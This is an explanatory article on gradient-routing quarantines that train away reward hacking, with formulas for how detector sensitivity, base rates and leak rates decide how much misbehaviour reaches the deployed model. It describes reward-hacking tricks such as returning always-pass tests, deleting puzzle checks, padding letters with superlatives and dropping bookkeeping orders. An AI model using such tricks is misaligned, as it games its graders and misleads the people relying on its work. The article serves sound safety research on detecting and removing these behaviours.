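# How much misbehaviour reaches a deployed model when an imperfect detector decides what training isolates

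## What is a detector-gated quarantine, and what errors can its detector make?

A detector-gated quarantine is a way to train an AI model on data that includes bad examples and later remove what the model learned from them. An automatic classifier, the detector, examines each piece of training data and flags any that appears to contain misbehaviour. Flagged pieces can change only a removable part of the model, which the developer deletes before release. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying technique as a general way to control which region of a network learns from which data. Researchers have since used it to keep knowledge of virology or cybersecurity in a detachable module and, in 2026, to remove cheating habits that models pick up in training.

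Bad data that the detector misses trains the part of the model that people will use, while clean data that it flags by mistake trains only the part that the developer discards. How much misbehaviour survives in the released model depends on how often each error happens, how much of the training data is bad, and how much the model learns from a single missed example.

### How a model learns, and learns to cheat

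A language model is a calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. The calculation, called the forward pass, takes in text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Training compares those probabilities with a target and summarises the mismatch as one number, the loss. Backpropagation then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimiser moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with new data.

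The gradient has a separate entry for every weight, and the gradient for a batch is the sum of each example's contribution. The quarantine depends on this structure, which lets a developer cancel one example's contribution to some of the weights and leave everything else unchanged.

In supervised training, the developer supplies examples, and the loss is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grading program gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the update makes higher-scoring attempts more probable. Developers usually start with supervised training on a large body of text and use reinforcement learning later, in a stage called post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training techniques.

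Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on a task's grading without doing what the task intended. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, studied it in a number puzzle. The model receives a few integers and a target, and must combine the integers, using each once, into an expression that equals the target. It returns a solution and a test that checks it, both as code, and earns full reward if the solution passes that test. A model can get that reward by returning a test that passes everything, or by deleting the check that each integer appears only once. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of reward hacking, includes a milder case in which a grader scores a recommendation letter partly on its number of positive words, and the model fills the letter with superlatives.

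The share of bad examples in a supervised dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the share can change during training, because the model generates its own training data and tricks that earn reward become more frequent. In the puzzle experiment, the model cheated on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning began. Later, with the quarantine still attached, it used the always-pass test on up to 38% of attempts.

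### The quarantine, step by step

GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), a method from Ward and colleagues, illustrates the general pattern well. It freezes an existing model and adds two small, equal-sized sets of new weights to every layer. One set, the deployed weights (usually called "retain" weights in the papers), stays in the released model. The other set is the quarantine (the "forget" weights). In an eight-billion-parameter model, the two sets together make up about 0.7% of the parameters.

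Both sets are active while the model works on a task, so both shape what it produces. The detector then judges the result. What it judges may be a document, a demonstration or one attempt at a task, and "episode" will stand for any of these. A gate, the rule that turns the detector's verdict into permission to change weights, comes next. Flagged episodes update only the quarantine. Unflagged episodes update both sets. If d is 1 for a flagged episode and 0 for an unflagged one, and g and h are the gradients that the episode produces in the deployed weights and in the quarantine, GRAFT's updates follow

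change in deployed weights ∝ −Σ (1 − d) g

change in quarantine ∝ −Σ (1 + d) h

The factor (1 + d) doubles the quarantine's update on flagged episodes to make up for cancelling the other half of the update. Without this doubling, training would push less strongly toward flagged behaviour, and the detector would indirectly act as a reward signal.

Part of the training happens with the quarantine switched off, so that the model is trained directly in the form people will use. Without this, deleting the quarantine at the end can leave the model incoherent. When Ward and colleagues left this part out, it made no significant difference in the number puzzle, but performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of six toy environments.

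| Training data | Quarantine during the forward pass | Deployed weights change? | Quarantine changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged episode | on | no | yes |
| Unflagged episode | on | yes | yes |
| Episode from a quarantine-off run | off | yes | no |

When training ends, the developer deletes the quarantine and releases what remains.

The same scheme works from the start of a model's training. Cloud and colleagues added neurons to chosen layers of a small model and trained it on children's stories, treating stories about trees and forests as the unwanted material. They then deleted the added neurons and repaired the damage with very brief further training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, set aside part of the network itself, one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block, to hold biology knowledge from Wikipedia. Their rules for which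 data change which weights match the table above. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject its own removable module and tested the design in models of up to five billion parameters. They deliberately made the gate loose, so that data on a restricted subject always update the subject's module and, with a set probability (one half in their main experiment on real text), update the shared weights too. This improves competence but weakens isolation, since even correctly labelled data can teach the deployed weights something.

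A detector usually decides what to quarantine, but other methods are conceivable. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a LessWrong post that describes gradient routing as a way to quarantine unwanted behaviour, tries to do without labels. It sets the starting values of two add-on modules so that the gradients from cheating and from honest work separate on their own. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, while methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

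Two older remedies use the same detector differently. Filtering discards flagged episodes and trains the whole model on everything else, including the episodes the detector missed. A reward penalty, which exists only in reinforcement learning, lowers the score of flagged episodes, so cheating that the detector misses earns more reward than cheating it flags. With a quarantine, missed episodes still update the deployed weights, but perhaps by less than in ordinary training, because the quarantine may already hold the features those episodes use and take up part of the update. Cloud and colleagues named this effect absorption.

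### The detector as a screening test

A detector that either flags an episode or doesn't has the same four possible outcomes as a medical test that comes back positive or negative. In an illustrative training run of 100,000 episodes, 5% contain misbehaviour, and the detector flags 80% of those and 2% of the clean ones.

| | Bad episodes | Clean episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 caught | 1,900 false alarms | 5,900 |
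| Not flagged | 1,000 missed | 93,100 correctly passed | 94,100 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The base rate b is the share of all episodes that are bad, here 5%. Sensitivity s, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of bad episodes that the detector flags, here 4,000 of 5,000, or 80%. The false-alarm rate f is the share of clean episodes that it flags, here 1,900 of 95,000, or 2%. Since s and f are each calculated from a single column of the table, neither changes merely because bad episodes become rarer.

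Reading along the rows gives different numbers. Precision is the share of flagged episodes that are really bad, 4,000 of 5,900, or 68%. In the lower row, 1,000 of the 94,100 unflagged episodes are bad, which is 1.1%. In symbols,

precision = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

bad share of unflagged episodes = b(1 − s) / [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, rises and falls with the base rate of misbehaviour, and so does the share of unflagged episodes that are bad. If the base rate falls to 0.5% with the same illustrative detector, there are 500 bad episodes, of which the detector catches 400 and misses 100. The number of clean episodes hardly changes, so false alarms stay close to their earlier level, at 1,990. Precision drops from 68% to 17%, but the unflagged episodes include a smaller share of bad ones than before, about one in a thousand.

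A detector's reported precision describes the flagged episodes, which train only the quarantine. The deployed weights learn from the episodes in the lower row, and a detector with poor precision may still leave very little misbehaviour there. False alarms reduce the good training that reaches the deployed weights. In both versions of the example, 2% of the clean episodes never update them.

Both base rates are plausible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tested AI agents on tasks that offer shortcuts, found exploit rates from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with several models below 1%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions that such rates depend on the particular tasks and the software around the model, so they indicate a range, not a value to plug in. Low precision also occurs in training-data filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite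 a classifier for hazardous biology with 98% sensitivity and 44% precision, which led its users to remove more than 8% of their data.

### What carries over from one pool of data to another

It is well known that a detector's precision depends on the base rate, but developers seldom observe this because they rarely know which of their flags are wrong. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tested a detector that scanned stock-index futures for sudden moves and treated each one as the mark of a scheduled economic announcement. Official calendars showed which detections were real. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, where every candidate was a true announcement, none of the detections was false. On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of candidates were true and 9.0% of detections were false. On ordinary mid-month business days, only about a tenth of candidates were true and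 81.7% of detections were false. Precision averaged 95.5% across the first two groups, so anyone who expected the same in the third would have greatly overestimated its actual precision of 18.3%.

The detector's sensitivity differed between pools in Huang and colleagues' data. It caught 126 of 140 announcements (90%) on the Federal Reserve's dates, while their counts for the mid-month pool imply about 66%. Their argument that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are the measures a developer can carry from one pool to another therefore holds only roughly, and sensitivity needs to be measured again on each new kind of data.

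They also isolated the effect of the false-alarm rate by running two detectors, with thresholds that look equally strict, on the same artificial price data at a range of base rates. At a base rate of 2%, one had a precision of 0.053 and the other 0.882, because their false-alarm rates were 36.1% and 0.27%. The worse detector compared price moves over two minutes with the typical variation over one second without the necessary correction, so its threshold of "ten standard deviations" was much less strict than it sounds. When nearly all episodes are clean, even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true detections, and the nominal threshold is no guide to that rate.

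Measured rates for detectors of reward hacking vary nearly as much. Quan and colleagues tested six general-purpose language models as detectors, with no special training and a common threshold. The lowest false-alarm rates were 2.2% and 3.5%, and the highest was 35.3%. At the highest rate, the illustrative run with a 5% base rate would produce about 33,500 false alarms, and precision would be about 11%. For the four strongest models with full coverage, sensitivity was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on two collections of long transcripts in which an agent uses tools than on the other material. Those collections also differ from the rest in subject, length and labelling, so the cause is uncertain. In the illustrative run, a drop in sensitivity from 80% to 55% would increase the number of missed bad episodes from 1,000 to 2,250.

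Detection is hard partly because an honest failure can look very like a hack. In both cases the score may be higher than the work deserves. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a bookkeeping task with this ambiguity. An agent must reconcile delivery orders, and its visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by dropping awkward orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. It can also get the quantities wrong and mark the order complete in good faith. Replaying each episode in a simulator established which had happened. Of 58 usable episodes, 14 were attempts to cheat, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes.

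A small detector, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gave very different results with two different prompts. With one, it caught 13 of the 14 attempts but raised false alarms on 24 of the 44 clean episodes, 20 of them honest failures. With the other, it raised no false alarms but caught only 4 attempts. A more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 9 with one false alarm, so a better detector can improve the trade-off between missed attempts and false alarms. With only 14 attempts to catch, these catch rates are imprecise, and the 95% interval around 9 in 14 runs from 39% to 84%.

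The two Llama prompts also illustrate the difference between the rows of the table. The cautious prompt had perfect precision, but 10 of the 53 episodes it left unflagged were attempts to cheat. About two in three of the trigger-happy prompt's flags were wrong, but only one of the 21 episodes it left unflagged was an attempt to cheat.

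## How do sensitivity, base rate and leak rates combine?

The harm from missed episodes depends on how much each one teaches the deployed weights, as well as on how many there are. If the quarantine absorbs most of what a missed episode would have taught, a thousand misses may do less damage than fifty would in ordinary training. Caught episodes can also do some damage if the quarantine leaks. The common unit for adding these effects is the amount that one bad episode would teach the deployed weights in ordinary training, with no gate or quarantine.

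The leak rate λ is the fraction of that amount that reaches the deployed weights. At a leak rate of 1 the quarantine makes no difference, and at 0 the deployed weights learn nothing bad from the episode. The average leak rate is λc for caught episodes and λm for missed ones.

Shilov and colleagues used this kind of unit. They trained ordinary models on English children's stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, the material they wanted to remove, and recorded how well each model predicted Spanish text. They then trained a model with a quarantine, leaving 20% of the Spanish unlabelled (144 million tokens, or word fragments), and deleted the quarantine. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

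### The formula, term by term

Take one training episode at random. It is bad with probability b. If it is bad, the detector catches it with probability s, and it then teaches the deployed weights λc units of misbehaviour. Caught episodes therefore contribute bsλc on average. The detector misses a bad episode with probability 1 − s, so missed episodes contribute b(1 − s)λm. Clean episodes teach no misbehaviour, whether or not the detector flags them. The sum is the residual exposure:

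R = b[sλc + (1 − s)λm]

Multiplying R by the number of episodes gives the total, in ordinary bad episodes.

This formula follows from the definitions and is not a published result, though Ward and colleagues state half of it in words. They write that what the deployed weights learn from undetected hacks depends on how often those hacks appear and how much each one changes those weights, which corresponds to b(1 − s)λm. They need no term for caught episodes because GRAFT cancels a flagged episode's entire direct update to the deployed weights.

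The false-alarm rate f does not appear here because false alarms add no misbehaviour, though f still matters when setting the detector's threshold. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found consistent results with a related method, in which selected training examples carry an extra instruction that the developer drops at deployment. Missed examples increased the leakage of unwanted traits at every error rate tested, while false alarms changed it comparatively little.

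The formula depends on several simplifying assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Section that relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak rates are constant | The quarantine may absorb more after it has learned from more caught episodes | How much does a missed episode teach the deployed weights? |
| Episodes add up | The first few bad episodes may matter more, or less, than later ones | How does leaked training turn into misbehaviour? |
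| Misses are random | The detector may overlook one kind of misbehaviour every time | What happens when the detector has blind spots and training can find them? |
| The base rate is fixed | Reinforcement learning can make a rewarded trick more common | What happens when the detector has blind spots and training can find them? |
| False alarms matter only as lost training | They can be costly enough to change the best threshold | What do false alarms cost, and where should the threshold sit? |
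| The gate is all-or-nothing | A gate can quarantine part of an update | When is a soft gate better than a hard one? |
| The developer knows b and s | Missed episodes are hard to count | How can a developer estimate what the detector missed? |

The assumption that the effects of episodes add up holds less well in reinforcement learning. In the algorithm that Ward and colleagues used, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group average. A successful hack raises that average, which makes honest attempts look worse by comparison. A caught hack could thus affect the deployed weights without updating them directly. Ward and colleagues therefore left flagged attempts out of the average, although those attempts still count towards the measure of spread that scales every update.

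### Filtering, a sealed quarantine and a leaky one

With filtering, λc = 0 and λm = 1, so the formula reduces to R = b(1 − s). In the illustrative run of 100,000 episodes, 5,000 are bad and sensitivity is 80%, so filtering leaves 1,000 bad episodes.

Industrial quality control uses a similar calculation. Case, Bennett and Schmidt derived formulas for average outgoing quality, the quality of goods after inspection, when inspectors make both kinds of error. They needed separate expressions for nine inspection policies. Exposure after filtering similarly depends on whether the developer makes up for discarded data by training longer on what remains. If the illustrative run still used 100,000 training examples after filtering, drawn from the 94,100 unflagged episodes, the exposure would be about 1,063 instead of 1,000.

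If nothing leaks from quarantine, caught episodes don't affect the deployed weights, and R = b(1 − s)λm. With an illustrative λm of 0.02, the 1,000 missed episodes affect the weights as much as 20 ordinary ones. Halving either λm or the share of bad episodes that the detector misses would halve R.

Isolation beats filtering only if λm is less than 1, and a removable module does not guarantee that. Cloud and colleagues tested a design called DEMix, in which one module processes only labelled unwanted stories and another processes everything else. The removable module never processed the unlabelled stories, so it could not learn from them. Unless every unwanted story had a label, deleting the module made the model better at predicting unwanted stories, because the remaining module had trained on far more text. Such a design has λm close to 1 and does no better than filtering.

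Some missed episodes can also bypass a working quarantine. In a supervised experiment, Ward and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on agents' coding attempts, half of which contained reward hacking. They labelled a random 20% of the hacking attempts. They trained the deployed weights on a random 1% of the unlabelled data, including hacking attempts, with the quarantine switched off. The quarantine could not absorb those hacking attempts, so if each leaked at full strength, they alone added about 0.01 to the average λm, half of the illustrative 0.02.

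Now suppose the seal is imperfect and λc is 0.05. The 4,000 caught episodes then teach as much as 200 ordinary ones, and the 1,000 missed episodes still teach as much as 20, for a total of 220. The next table gives illustrative totals for this and other cases at two levels of sensitivity.

| Method | λc | λm | Residual at s = 80% | Residual at s = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
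| Filtering | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Quarantine, perfect seal | 0 | 0.02 | 20 | 5 |
| Quarantine, slight leak | 0.001 | 0.02 | 24 | 9.75 |
| Quarantine, equal leak rates | 0.02 | 0.02 | 100 | 100 |
| Quarantine, leaky seal | 0.05 | 0.02 | 220 | 242.5 |

### How caught episodes leak

Leaks usually happen because flagged data can still change some of the weights that the developer keeps. Cloud and colleagues' original method blocks updates only in chosen layers. Shilov and colleagues point out that even in those layers, it doesn't block updates to the weights that carry each layer's result back to the rest of the network. In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues let Spanish text update the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into numbers, because Spanish has so many words that English lacks.

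Developers may loosen the seal on purpose, for example to give trusted users a more capable version of the model with the quarantine attached. When Shilov and colleagues sealed off biology tightly, that version was poor at biology. They then let biology articles update the embeddings and some other shared weights. The full version improved greatly, but the version without the quarantine also kept more biology. It knew about as much as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computation. The figure was 1% with the tight seal and about 5% with filtering, so the loose quarantine leaked enough to do worse than filtering. The loose design also had a larger quarantine and more training with the quarantine off, so the seal may not explain the whole difference.

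Roland and colleagues' deliberately loose gate lets flagged data update the shared weights half the time. If those updates leak at the same rate as missed episodes, λc is half of λm, and even a perfect detector leaves half as much misbehaviour as one that catches nothing.

A leak rate can in principle be negative. Cloud and colleagues allowed a negative learning rate for flagged text in the original part of the chosen layers, which pushes those weights away from the unwanted material. The episodes the detector catches would then offset some of what the model learns from the ones it misses.

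Published leakage figures do not separate λc from λm. Shilov and colleagues divide the equivalent amount of ordinary data by the amount of missed data alone, so anything that leaks from caught data counts against the missed data. In the notation used here, their measure is

leakage = λm + λc · s / (1 − s)

For the illustrative leaky quarantine, this comes to 220 / 1,000, or 0.22, which is eleven times the true λm. The Spanish run gives 965,000 / 144 million, or 0.0067. Since the labels caught 80% of the Spanish, s / (1 − s) is 4, and λc can't have been more than about 0.0017 even if all the leakage came from caught text. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because deleting part of a network can make its predictions artificially bad, and Shilov and colleagues did not apply their usual correction for this when they measured leakage.

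Repeating the measurement at several sensitivities would separate the two rates. If both are constant, leakage plotted against s / (1 − s) is a straight line with intercept λm and slope λc.

### When better detection stops helping

The effect of a small improvement in sensitivity is the derivative

dR/ds = b(λc − λm)

Raising sensitivity reduces the residual only if caught episodes leak less than missed ones. In the illustrative run, each extra percentage point of sensitivity moves 50 of the 5,000 bad episodes from missed, where each leaks 0.02, to caught. With a perfect seal, caught episodes leak nothing, so the residual falls by 1 per point. With λc = 0.05, each of the 50 leaks 0.03 more than before, so the residual rises by 1.5 per point, and raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% increases it from 220 to 242.5.

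The leak rate for missed episodes, λm, should normally be higher than the rate for caught ones, λc, because a missed episode can update everything that a caught one can, and the deployed weights as well. A design that switches off the deployed part of the network while it processes flagged data could reverse this order. Shilov and colleagues tested such a variant and note that it still lets flagged data update some shared weights. With most of the network off, the model's predictions on that data would be worse, and the larger errors could change the shared weights more than a missed episode would. This mechanism is possible, but nobody has measured λc above λm as a result of it.

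The derivative also treats λm as fixed, although a better detector gives the quarantine more bad examples to learn from. If that improves absorption, λm falls as s rises, and the full derivative (with λc still constant) is

dR/ds = b(λc − λm) + b(1 − s) · dλm/ds

The last term is then negative, so better detection helps more than the simple version implies. If raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% also halved λm to 0.01, the residual in the illustrative run with a perfect seal would fall from 20 to 2.5 instead of 5. With the leaky seal, it would still rise, from 220 to 240.

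Epidemiologists have found a similar asymmetry in models of testing and isolation. *Testing and Isolation Efficacy* (Gharouni, Abdelmalek and colleagues, 2022) derived how strongly each part of a testing programme reduces the spread of a disease. More effective isolation always helped. More testing usually did too, but very high testing rates could increase spread, because people infected while waiting for a negative result could not take another test until it arrived. This effect was usually weak, and its mechanism has no counterpart in a training quarantine.

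A leaky seal also changes the comparison with filtering, which has no leak from caught episodes. A quarantine leaves less exposure than filtering only while

s < (1 − λm) / (1 − λm + λc)

For λm = 0.02 and λc = 0.05, the limit is a sensitivity of about 95.1%, above which filtering leaves less misbehaviour than the quarantine. At 98% sensitivity in the illustrative run, filtering would leave 100 and the quarantine would leave 247.

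Experiments fit this pattern if their quarantines leaked little, which would put the limit close to 100%. In Cloud and colleagues' experiment with children's stories, the quarantine removed more than filtering did whenever some unwanted stories lacked labels, but filtering was more robust to later retraining on unwanted stories when all of them had labels. Shilov and colleagues varied sensitivity and the false-alarm rate across their full ranges in the Spanish task, and the quarantine did better at most settings with less than perfect sensitivity.

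Shilov and colleagues found the quarantine's advantage particularly large at sensitivities of 40% to 80%, whereas with constant leak rates its advantage in exposure should be greatest when the detector catches almost nothing. One possible reason is that absorption is weak when the quarantine has few labelled examples to learn from. Another is that their measure, the error in predicting Spanish, responds less to extra exposure once a model has seen a lot of Spanish.

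### Whether to improve the detector or the seal

A developer can compare the two products in the formula. Caught episodes contribute sλc and missed ones contribute (1 − s)λm, and caught episodes are the larger source when

λc > λm (1 − s) / s

With λm = 0.02 and 80% sensitivity, caught episodes contribute more to the residual than missed ones when λc is above 0.005. At 95% sensitivity, this threshold falls to about 0.001, so a better detector requires a lower λc to keep caught episodes from dominating. A perfect detector would leave a residual of bλc.

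In the illustrative run with λc = 0.05, halving λc cuts the residual from 220 to 120, while halving λm only cuts it to 210. With λc = 0.001, raising sensitivity to 90% cuts the residual from 24 to 14.5, while halving λc only cuts it to 22. These comparisons leave out cost, so a developer who can seal the quarantine cheaply might do that first in either case.

The closest published model comes from epidemiology. Grantz, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing and evaluating the impact of test-trace-isolate programs*, modelled COVID-19 programmes that find a share ρ of infections. People in isolation pass on only a fraction γ of the infections they otherwise would, mainly because isolation usually starts after they have become infectious. If nobody traces contacts, their equations reduce the average number of new infections per case by the factor

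ργ + (1 − ρ)

This is the bracket in the formula for R, with ρ for s, γ for λc, and λm equal to 1.

Grantz and colleagues found that the share of cases detected mattered most for controlling the disease in almost all scenarios, because undetected cases spread it at full strength. When a programme found only 10% of cases and took a week to isolate them, isolating them sooner achieved little. Once it found over 30%, faster isolation could be nearly as valuable as more detection if contact tracing was weak. With an absorbing quarantine, the deployed model learns much less from missed episodes than it would in ordinary training, so reducing leaks can become the priority at a much lower level of detection.

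### What the base rate changes

The base rate multiplies the whole bracket, so if it falls from 5% to 0.5% and everything else stays the same, each illustrative residual falls to a tenth. The residual drops from 1,000 to 100 for filtering, from 20 to 2 for the sealed quarantine, and from 220 to 22 for the leaky one.

The relative reduction in exposure is the same at both base rates. Compared with ordinary training, filtering removes 80% of the exposure, the sealed quarantine 99.6% and the leaky one 95.6%. The detector's precision drops sharply at the lower base rate, so precision is a poor measure of how well the gate works.

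This depends on the leak rates staying fixed. At the lower base rate, the quarantine trains on 400 caught episodes instead of 4,000, which may be too few for it to form the features that absorb missed episodes. If that raised λm from 0.02 to 0.1, the sealed quarantine would leave 10 rather than 2, and the relative reduction would drop to 98%.

### Misbehaviour from before training

R counts only what the current training adds. A model may already misbehave because of its earlier training, and a gate on new data does not necessarily change that. If E₀ stands for the starting misbehaviour, expressed as the number of ordinary bad episodes that would have produced it, then after N episodes

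total exposure = E₀ + NR

Suppose E₀ is 300 in the illustrative run. Replacing filtering with a sealed quarantine reduces the new exposure fiftyfold, from 1,000 to 20, but reduces the total only about fourfold, from 1,300 to 320. Once NR is well below E₀, improving the gate further has little effect on the total.

Ward and colleagues' coding experiment illustrates why the starting term needs to be separate. They trained one model on data after removing every example of reward hacking, so R was zero or close to it. When explicitly prompted to subvert the tasks, this model did so about 30% of the time, roughly the same rate as before training.

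The model trained with GRAFT did not hack on any of the 99 test tasks under the same prompt. In the number puzzle, the deployed model cheated on 1.6% of attempts, down from 4.7% before reinforcement learning. Neither result fits a fixed E₀, under which training can add misbehaviour but never remove it. E₀ is better treated as a starting level that training can lower, although the coding experiment's exact rates are uncertain because it had only one training run per method.

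## How much does a missed episode teach the deployed weights?

In the illustrative run, missed episodes had a leak rate of 0.02, so fifty of them did as much harm as one bad episode in ordinary training. That rate is about the highest Shilov and colleagues measured in their largest bilingual model. Missed episodes are free to change the deployed weights, and researchers only partly understand why the weights learn so little from them. Whether other quarantines can keep leakage this low depends on the reason.

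### Why a quarantine might absorb what the detector misses

A missed episode updates both parts of the model, so the training rules do nothing to protect the deployed weights from it. Cloud and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that protection comes instead from what the quarantine has already learned. Caught episodes create features in the quarantine (internal patterns that respond to something in the input) that are useful beyond those episodes. These features are active when the model processes a similar episode that the detector missed, so the model predicts that episode better. Because prediction errors drive learning, smaller errors leave less for the deployed weights to learn. Cloud and colleagues add that absorption may strengthen the features that cause it.

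An illustrative calculation, which comes from none of the papers, gives a sense of how this could work. Suppose a bad habit has strength u in the deployed weights and v in the quarantine, and the model has fully learned it when u + v = 1. The remaining error is 1 − u − v, and each episode strengthens the parts it can update in proportion to that error. Every bad episode updates the quarantine, but only missed ones update the deployed weights, so u grows 1 − s times as fast as v. If both start at zero, learning stops at

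u = (1 − s) / (2 − s)

When the detector catches 80% of misbehaving episodes, the deployed weights end up with about 0.17 of the habit. If the detected episodes were filtered out of training instead, the weights would eventually learn the whole habit, given enough missed episodes.

A network with several layers can separate the two parts more sharply. Its output depends on products of weights from successive layers, and the gradient of one weight in a product is proportional to the other weight. Strong features therefore receive larger updates than weak ones. If u and v grow in proportion to their current size as well as to the error, then

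u / u₀ = (v / v₀)^(1 − s)

where u₀ and v₀ are the starting strengths. If both start at 0.01, 80% sensitivity now leaves u at about 0.025, because the quarantine's early lead compounds.

Errors shrink in both versions, which benefits the deployed weights. In the layered version, the quarantine also receives a growing share of each missed episode's update. Ward and colleagues call the first effect inoculation and only the second absorption. Cloud and colleagues' conjecture covers both effects, and both lower λm.

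Neither effect can occur if the quarantine is inactive when the model processes a missed episode, as it was in the DEMix design.

Cloud and colleagues also tested labels that covered only a few words. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on web text and treated the word "California" as the labelled material. When the model had to predict that word, they let the gradient through only one dimension of the signal between layers, in 13 of the model's 20 layers. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with this dimension, but Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento also ranked near the top, although their gradients had not been confined. The model had evidently learned to represent related words along the same dimension. The test does not establish that the rest of the network learned any less about those related words.

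Their virology experiment comes closer to establishing that. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they confined the gradients for 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of units and then deleted those units. They repaired the model with a little general text, then retrained it on two biology documents to check whether the knowledge quickly returned. Its loss on a set of hazardous biology texts was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text. The increase on biology was 0.171 when they excluded the 20 labelled words, so most of the damage was to predictions of other words. But those other words appeared in the same kinds of passages as the labelled ones, which is an easier case than a document with no labels.

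### Measuring the leak with two languages

Shilov and colleagues' method, Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM), sorts training data into three groups. Text confidently labelled "unwanted" updates only the quarantine. Text confidently labelled "clean" updates only the deployed weights, with the quarantine off. All other text updates the whole network. For text labelled "unwanted", SGTM runs backpropagation normally, then sets the deployed weights' gradients to zero before the optimiser uses them.

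Cloud and colleagues' version blocks the gradient partway through backpropagation, which also changes the gradients of earlier layers. SGTM avoids this by masking gradients only after backpropagation is complete.

For the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate the English stories into Spanish. The largest model they trained had 64 million parameters. Its quarantine consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide any chosen share of the Spanish labels.

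With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, 144 million missed tokens taught this model as much as an estimated 965,000 would in ordinary training, a leakage of about 0.7%. The estimate comes from interpolating between the two ordinary models with the closest losses. Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, whereas for filtering it is 100% by definition.

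This measure equals λm + λc · s / (1 − s), so it also counts leaks from caught data. The multiplier on λc rises steeply as the labels improve. It is 1.5 when the detector misses 40% of the bad tokens, 4 when it misses 20% and 99 when it misses 1%. With an illustrative λc of 0.0001, caught data would add 0.00015 to the measured leakage when the detector misses 40%, and about 0.01 when it misses 1%. Measured leakage could therefore rise with better labels even if absorption had not weakened.

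Several features of the experiment probably made absorption easy. The tokeniser was built mainly for English and needs more tokens for Spanish, so Spanish made up about 61% of the data. Even with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the quarantine still had about 574 million labelled tokens to learn from. Spanish is also recognisable from almost any phrase, whereas an attempt to cheat can look much like an honest failure. Shilov and colleagues also hid labels at random, so the missed stories were the same kind as the caught ones.

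Every missed Spanish story also went into the uncertain group, where the quarantine is on. A real detector will sometimes confidently put a bad episode in the clean group, where the quarantine is off and cannot absorb it. If an illustrative 5% of missed episodes went there and leaked at full strength, they would add 0.05 to the average λm, about seven times the total leakage measured with 20% of the labels missing.

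### Does the leak shrink in larger models?

Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment in models of 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and the larger models had lower leakage at every level of missing labels. This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more data, and the largest trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest. The largest model's quarantine therefore trained on far more labelled Spanish, which could improve absorption by itself. The quarantine's 64 hidden units also made up an eighth of each layer's hidden units in the smallest model and only a thirty-second in the largest.

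Leakage is also a fraction of a growing amount of missed data. If a model processes eight times as much missed data, its leakage rate has to fall to an eighth to keep the absolute amount constant. In data poisoning, attackers plant harmful examples in training data, and research cited by Shilov and colleagues found that the number of examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If unwanted behaviour works the same way, the absolute amount that leaks matters more than the fraction, and the risk could stay constant or even grow while the leakage rate falls.

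### Looking for absorption in the gradients

Absorption would produce low leakage, but low leakage does not show where the updates went. To find out, Shilov and colleagues took a bilingual model trained with perfect labels, removed all masking and measured the gradients that individual test stories produced. They divided the size of the gradient in each part of the model by the size of that part's weights to get a relative rate of change.

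Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the quarantine than in the deployed weights, and English stories did the opposite. The quarantine also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. Nothing forced the Spanish updates into the quarantine during this test, so the result supports the idea that a trained quarantine attracts them.

The deployed weights' gradients were nearly as large for Spanish as for English, although one might expect much smaller gradients for Spanish if the quarantine were absorbing it. The relative measure also understates the change in the deployed weights. The quarantine held only about a thirty-second of the weights in each layer, so the same relative change is considerably larger in absolute terms in the deployed weights.

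Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. A Spanish story could cause a large update that mostly adjusts things both languages share, such as how to keep track of characters, and adds little Spanish. Their measurement cannot test this explanation. It also describes the end of a run in which every label was correct, but absorption has to work during training, while the quarantine is still learning and some labels are missing.

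Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in exploratory experiments with small reinforcement-learning environments, but found no strong separation between the gradients of their two adapters. They describe their evidence for absorption as weak. They did not publish these runs in detail, so it is hard to tell whether absorption was absent or gradient size was a poor way to detect it.

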